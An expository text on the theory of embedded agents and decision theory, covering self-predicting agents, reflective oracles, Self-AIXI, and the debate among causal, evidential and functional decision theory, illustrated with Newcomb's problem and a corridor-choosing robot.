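Other theorists let the agent predict its own actions and try to make the predictions harmless. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe a "physicalistic model" in which the environment has a hidden state s that can affect both what the agent observes and what it does. The agent's model μ assigns a probability to the hidden state together with each possible history of actions a and observations e:

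μ(s, history) = μ(s) × the product, over all steps i, of μ(a<sub>i</sub> | s, past) × μ(e<sub>i</sub> | s, past, a<sub>i</sub>).

The terms that represent the agent's actions are its self-model. In this model, an action is both a means to an end and evidence. For example, looking at cat pictures online may be a way to procrastinate and a sign that the air in the room is bad.

Everitt and colleagues require the agent's self-model to give every action a probability above zero, because the agent could not consider an action with zero probability. Yet the agent's policy is deterministic, so its self-model gives some chance to actions that the agent certainly won't take. They accept this mismatch because the agent could not deliberate without it.

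The agent can then evaluate an action in two ways. It can update its beliefs about the hidden state as if it had learned that it would take the action, or it can treat the action as an intervention and leave those beliefs unchanged. In the cosmic-ray case, if the robot updates, it treats damage as certain given that it takes A. If it treats A as an intervention, it keeps the chance of damage at one in a million, so A looks safe. But an intervention is defined only in a model that specifies what causes what, so the agent must already know where its decision fits in that model.

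### An oracle that can answer questions about its own users

An agent that predicts itself can also run into the contradiction of Ismael's box, which flashes whichever light the announcer doesn't name. Theorists avoid it with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A machine can query the oracle about whether a given machine will output 1 with probability greater than p, even if the given machine uses the same oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives the rule for machines that always produce an answer. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p, answers no if it is below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

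Suppose a corridor robot asks whether it will take A with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer suggests:

- If the oracle always answers yes, the robot never takes A, so the answer is wrong.
- If the oracle always answers no, the robot always takes A, so the answer is wrong again.
- If the oracle tosses a fair coin, the robot takes A with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case in which the oracle may toss a coin.

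The announcer in Ismael's example had to name one light, so she couldn't use this solution. It has a drawback for the robot too, because the robot's route is now random. Benja Fallenstein and her colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects. No ordinary program can compute one exactly, but later work showed that a program can approximate some of them with guesses that eventually converge. The program can't compute how close its current guess is.

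For a robot that does whatever the oracle suggests, "always yes", "always no" and a fair coin are all consistent answers, so whoever chooses among them controls the robot. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about powerful predictors, but add that the agent chose how to respond to predictions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) considers oracles whose published answers influence the events they describe. The paper proposes a version that treats all self-fulfilling answers even-handedly, to keep the oracle from acting as an agent itself.

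### Planning one step at a time

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, plans its whole future in advance and never predicts its own behaviour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. It has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy. For each available action, it estimates the total reward it would receive if it took that action now and then behaved as it expects to. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

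This choice is at least as good, by the agent's own estimates, as what it would otherwise have expected to do. The agent then treats the action as new evidence about its policy, so it comes to expect similar improvements in future. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI on average. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

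Self-prediction is useful when an agent doesn't fully control its future actions. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

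The same caution can hold an agent back. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that staying put is worth 5, arriving is worth 10 and drowning is worth −100. If q is the agent's credence that it would swim, jumping in is worth

10q − 100(1 − q),

which is more than 5 only if q is above about 0.95. An agent with less trust in itself stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

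Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy", and they conjecture that it normally is. Wyeth objects that this nearly assumes the conclusion. He also points out that they assume Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers possible but give no example where it is, though reflective oracles supply one. Wyeth offered a more transparent theorem about self-trust to replace the first assumption, but later noted that its proof was broken.

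### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about itself and its environment, so learning about one doesn't change its beliefs about the other. The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues instead have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they update these beliefs on their own actions as well as on what they observe.

Suppose the corridor robot's sensor is broken and it considers two universes equally likely. In the first, a firm that values speed built both the robot and the building. Its robots take A with probability 0.8, and the firm keeps A clear 90 per cent of the time. In the second, the firm values economy. Its robots take A with probability 0.2, and A is clear 20 per cent of the time.

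- Before the robot considers its own action, its credence that A is clear is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.55. The expected time for A is (0.55 × 5) + (0.45 × 12) = 8.15 minutes, so B, at 8 minutes, looks better.
- Given that the robot takes A, its credence in the first universe rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Its credence that A is clear becomes (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.76, and the expected time falls to 6.68 minutes.

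An embedded Bayesian agent uses the second calculation and takes A, even though taking A does nothing to clear the corridor. Critics of this kind of reasoning would say the robot should use the first calculation.

Neither of the two universes contains a robot that performs this calculation, so the robot's beliefs leave out the kind of agent it is. Meulemans and colleagues need the agent's beliefs to give the true universe some weight, a condition known as a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet, especially when two agents try to predict each other. If we add each agent's policy to the other's list of possibilities, their beliefs change. Their policies may then change too, and the new policies may not be on the lists.

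Reflective oracles break this circle, because a machine with the oracle can represent agents that use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that the programs it predicts can consult, and prove that it exists. Their main results are:

- **Prediction:** If the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, its predictions of its own actions and of its observations converge to the true probabilities. This happens with probability 1, even if other agents keep learning and changing.
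- **Behaviour:** Groups of such agents approach a state in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one, given its own beliefs about the universe and its place in it. This can include cooperation between similar agents.

An agent can make the best choice given its own beliefs and still pass up money. Imagine an agent that always takes the $5 and is convinced that in any universe where it took the $10 it would get nothing. It predicts its actions and its income perfectly, and taking the $5 is the best choice given what it believes. The convergence theorem doesn't rule this agent out, because the theorem covers only what actually happens. A broad enough set of possible universes will include some in which the $10 bill pays $10, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they have enough weight to change the agent's choice. Wyeth notes that his own version of such an agent never divides by zero,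 since it gives every finite history nonzero probability. He leaves open what happens as the probability of an action gets very close to zero.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model of actual behaviour can leave out. In its example, one action resets a hidden bit at random, the other leaves it unchanged, and each observation is a noisy reading of the bit. An agent could keep leaving the bit unchanged and become ever more certain of its value, so a model that covers every possible series of actions needs infinitely many states. But a simple controller that never leaves the bit unchanged for more than two steps in a row produces only a few distinct situations. A model of this controller and its environment together needs finitely many states, but it doesn't cover what would happen if the bit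 were left unchanged for longer. Likewise, a perfect model of a robot that always takes corridor B need not include the length of corridor A.

A predictor with a reflective oracle learns how the world responds to the actions the agent takes. Kusum proves that it learns a rule like "the world repeats each action back" however the actions arise. Wyeth and Hutter studied a predictor without an oracle, which can fail to learn such a rule. Kusum's proof compares the predictor with the oracle to a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. Even though this hypothesis uses the predictor's forecasts, it can be one of the hypotheses the predictor considers. The predictor's total disadvantage against it therefore has a fixed limit, which depends on the length of the rule. If the limit is 20 bits, the predictor can give the correct repetition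 a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, however long the sequence runs.

All these agents need more computing power than any physical machine could have, and the guarantees about how they predict each other hold only if they share an oracle or universal predictor. Wyeth and Hutter regard the unlimited computing power as the main limitation of reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, but they note that the oracle's converging guesses suggest a way to approximate AIXI. Wyeth adds that every agent inside a computationally limited universe must itself be limited, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents risks being a "theory of nothing". He studies them anyway because some problems, such as damage to an agent's code, don't depend on how fast the agent can compute. The work does not explain how an agent much smaller than its world should model that world, which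 was part of Demski and Garrabrant's original problem.

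## Can a decision control what it does not cause?

A robot that takes corridor A because robots like it usually find A clear is relying on something its choice does not cause. Drescher, who argued that deterministic machines can choose, thinks this general kind of reasoning is sometimes correct. In his example, determinism is true, and a predicate P is true of a complete state of the universe if the laws of physics imply that his right hand will be up exactly a billion years later. On a whim, he decides that he would like P to have been true of the universe a billion years ago. He raises his hand, and P was true then. He argues that P would have been false if he had kept his hand down.

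Drescher accepts that this is not causation. Causes come before their effects, and the ancient state led to the raised hand. If an intervention had forced his hand down, the universe a billion years ago would have been the same, so P would still have been true of it.

Whether he has a choice about P depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine him keeping his hand down. Drescher holds the laws fixed, so the past has to be different. David Lewis instead supposes that a law fails just before the act, so almost all of the past stays the same and P would still have been true. The example alone therefore doesn't prove that anyone has a choice about the past.

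### A million dollars and a copy

Nobody has much reason to care about P, but a good predictor can make similar facts valuable. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box A contains $1,000, and an opaque box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A woman may take only B or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already predicted her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in B if the prediction was that she would take only B, but left B empty if it was that she would take both.

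The prisoner's dilemma between exact copies has the same structure. A woman and her copy sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect without communicating. The payoffs to the woman are the same in both problems:

| Her choice | B is full, or the copy cooperates | B is empty, or the copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

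*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares three theories of what she should do. Under all three, she should maximise the expected value of her payoff, V, but each theory places her decision in a different part of her model of the world.

Causal decision theory treats the decision as a physical act and recommends the act with the best effects. She should maximise E(V | do(act)), where "do" marks an intervention. Her act has no effect on what is already in box B. If p is her credence that B is full, the two options are worth:

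- Only B: p × $1,000,000
- Both: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. For the same reason, she should defect against her copy.

Evidential decision theory treats the act as news and recommends the act that she would be happiest to learn she had done. She should maximise E(V | act), which takes into account what the act indicates about the prediction:

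- Only B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both: (0.01 × $1,001,000) + (0.99 × $1,000) = $11,000

She should take only B. Against an exact copy, cooperating indicates a payoff of $1,000,000 and defecting indicates $1,000, so she should cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues' embedded Bayesian agents reason this way.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats the decision as the output of a mathematical function of her beliefs, goals and observations. She should maximise E(V | do(output)). In her model, arrows run from this output to her act and to the prediction, because the predictor worked out what the function would produce. Taking only B is again worth $990,000 and taking both boxes $11,000, so she takes only B. She also cooperates with her copy, whose choice is an output of the same function.

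Evidential and functional decision theory give different recommendations in the following case. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor writes to her that he has sent the letter because either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying indicates a loss of $1,000 and refusing indicates a loss of $1,000,000, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. Causal and functional decision theory both recommend refusing, because whether she has termites is not affected by her payment and does not depend on the output of her decision function.

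### One event or one computation?

A version of Newcomb's problem can arise for the corridor robot. Suppose that both corridors lead to the same slow door, and that a porter can save the robot 4 minutes by holding it open. At nine o'clock, the porter runs a copy of the robot's program with the same map and the same sensor reading, which is "clear". He will hold the door open only if the copy chooses B. The robot reaches the junction at 9:05, and its map includes all this. Its trip will take:

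| Route | Door held open | Door left shut |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| B | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |

A program that treats the door as independent of its route will choose A, which is 3 minutes quicker whether the door is open or shut. The copy will have chosen A too, so the door will be shut and the trip will take 5 minutes. A program that treats its output as common to both machines will choose B and arrive in 4 minutes.

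If the decision is the event in the robot's memory at 9:05, it can't affect the door. If an engineer forced that event to B, a robot whose program chooses A would need 8 minutes. But if the decision is the result of the computation, it happens in both machines, and the door depends on it.

An engineer who knew the porter's plan could install a program that chooses B the night before. That would be ordinary causation, because both machines would then run the new program. Under causal decision theory, installing it is rational, but A is still the better choice once the porter has acted. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) similarly thinks that defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even if the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a theory is a poor account of rational choice if it implies that people should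 stop following it.

They say that two physical systems that compute the same function both "subjunctively depend" on it. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so someone who sees one answer can infer the other. The systems need not share a history, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic separately. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies a calculator's answer, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. But if her calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink, their colors don't depend on each other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

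In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) sum up functional decision theory as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action". The theory doesn't always recommend taking one box. Suppose that 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. Her prediction then doesn't depend on what anyone's decision function produces, so a functional decision theorist takes both.

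### What if the function had a different output?

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the robot's program is a function that gives A for a certain map and reading, it cannot give B for the same map and reading, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal 3159. Functional decision theory still requires the agent to work out what would follow if the function gave B.

Schwarz refereed the theory's founding paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he objects that we have no good model of such suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that rule, if the function's output were "take both", box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars. Conditionals with false "if" parts caused the same trouble in the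 five-and-ten problem.

Schwarz also asks whether the function's answers to other problems would stay the same if its answer to this one changed. If they wouldn't, an agent might choose an act here because of the advantages of a different act elsewhere. MacAskill adds that a world in which a sum had a different answer would presumably have different laws of nature, and perhaps no atoms. He concludes that functional decision theory is a "promissory note" and not yet a theory.

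Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the missing account is the main drawback of their theory. They reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be impossible. This reply helps with an agent that doesn't yet know its output, like the robot before it has compared the times. But they also want a woman who is almost certain she will take one box to keep asking what would happen if her function had chosen both, and ignorance can't explain how she should answer.

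They also argue that causal decision theory has the same problem. A deterministic agent can take only one action, yet the causal theorist tells it to imagine taking others. They say that if the idea of controlling a function's output makes no sense, neither does the idea of a deterministic agent controlling its act.

The two cases are not quite alike. For the robot's memory to register B instead of A, a few charges would have to be different. That conflicts with the past and the laws of nature but not with mathematics, and an engineer can make it happen. She can't change the function's output, only which function the machine computes. Abram Demski, in comments on MacAskill's essay, defends the comparison by arguing that physics is itself mathematics, so suppositions about physical events are ultimately mathematical too. A causal theorist need not accept this bold claim about physics.

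Schwarz proposes that the agent suppose something that is at least possible, "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar change and thought it would not help. The agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts her had made a different prediction, so she would still need a rule for what else changes when she does.

### Which function does a machine compute?

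Physical facts may not determine whether two machines compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer. If it means the opposite, the two calculators compute the same function. MacAskill thinks no further fact determines which description is correct, and therefore none determines whether a predictor is running your algorithm.

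This example is less damaging than it looks. Anyone who has seen one calculator's answer can work out what the other will display, whatever the sign means. A theory could rely on that systematic match instead of on sameness. Levinstein and Soares say they need an account of similarity between algorithms anyway, because a predictor may run only an approximation of the agent. They also say that no full account exists.

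The corridor robots are a harder case. If the only input is the sensor reading, the deliberating robot and the robot with the table compute the same function, since both give A for "clear" and B for "blocked". If the map is also an input, they compute different functions. This matters when the deliberating robot works out what would happen if its function gave B for "clear". The other robot would also turn into B if the sensor reading is the only input, but not if the map is an input too. Testing both robots with many maps would show how they differ, but the experimenter would still have to decide which differences matter.

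Demski replies that other theories need facts about computation too. Anyone who believes that minds are computations needs such facts to determine, for instance, whether an animal is suffering. He adds that suppositions about functions might be subjective, as a person's initial credences are. So the difficulty isn't unique to functional decision theory, but neither reply settles which description the robot should use.

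### What a decision is good for

Both sides can point to cases in which the rival theory seems absurd. Levinstein and Soares use one that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised against causal decision theory. Death, a perfect predictor, has arranged to be in whichever of two cities you will choose, Damascus or Aleppo. You value survival at $1,000. For $1, you can buy a truly random coin to choose for you, which gives you an even chance of escaping. If d is your credence that Death is in Damascus, causal decision theory values the options as follows:

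- Damascus: (1 − d) × $1,000
- Aleppo: d × $1,000
- The coin: (0.5 × $1,000) − $1 = $499

One of the cities is always worth at least $500, so according to the theory, you shouldn't buy the coin, even though you know you will die without it. Schwarz says most causal decision theorists don't accept that their theory gets this case wrong.

MacAskill's counterexample to functional decision theory has two open boxes. You can pay $100 to take Right or take Left for free, but you can see a bomb in Left that will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put it there because she predicted that you would take Right. Under functional decision theory, you should take Left, because if your function's output were "Left", there would almost certainly be no bomb. Demski compares complaining about this to complaining about a good bet after losing it. Before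 the prediction, a policy of taking Left is almost sure to save $100. But you are choosing after the prediction, when you can see that the policy has failed.

These cases depend on how far a decision's influence extends. On the causal view, it extends only to the decision's physical effects. On the evidential view, an agent should also value what her decision indicates, even if she has no influence over it. Under functional decision theory, she should choose as if she were determining what every system that computes her decision function will do.

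Carlsmith (2021) is willing to call this "control" in *Can you control the past?* He argues that if two deterministic software copies receive identical inputs, each can write on the other's whiteboard, light-years away, by writing on its own. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the essay, prefers to think of the agent as the algorithm that acts through all its copies, not as one copy that controls the others.

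Either way of speaking can give a decision a purpose beyond its effects, but neither adds a cause. Suppose the corridor robot runs a program that chooses B. The copy's decision at 9:00 leads the porter to hold the door open, and the robot's own decision at 9:05 turns its wheels towards B. If an engineer forces the robot's decision to A at 9:05, the door stays open and the robot arrives after 1 minute instead of 4.
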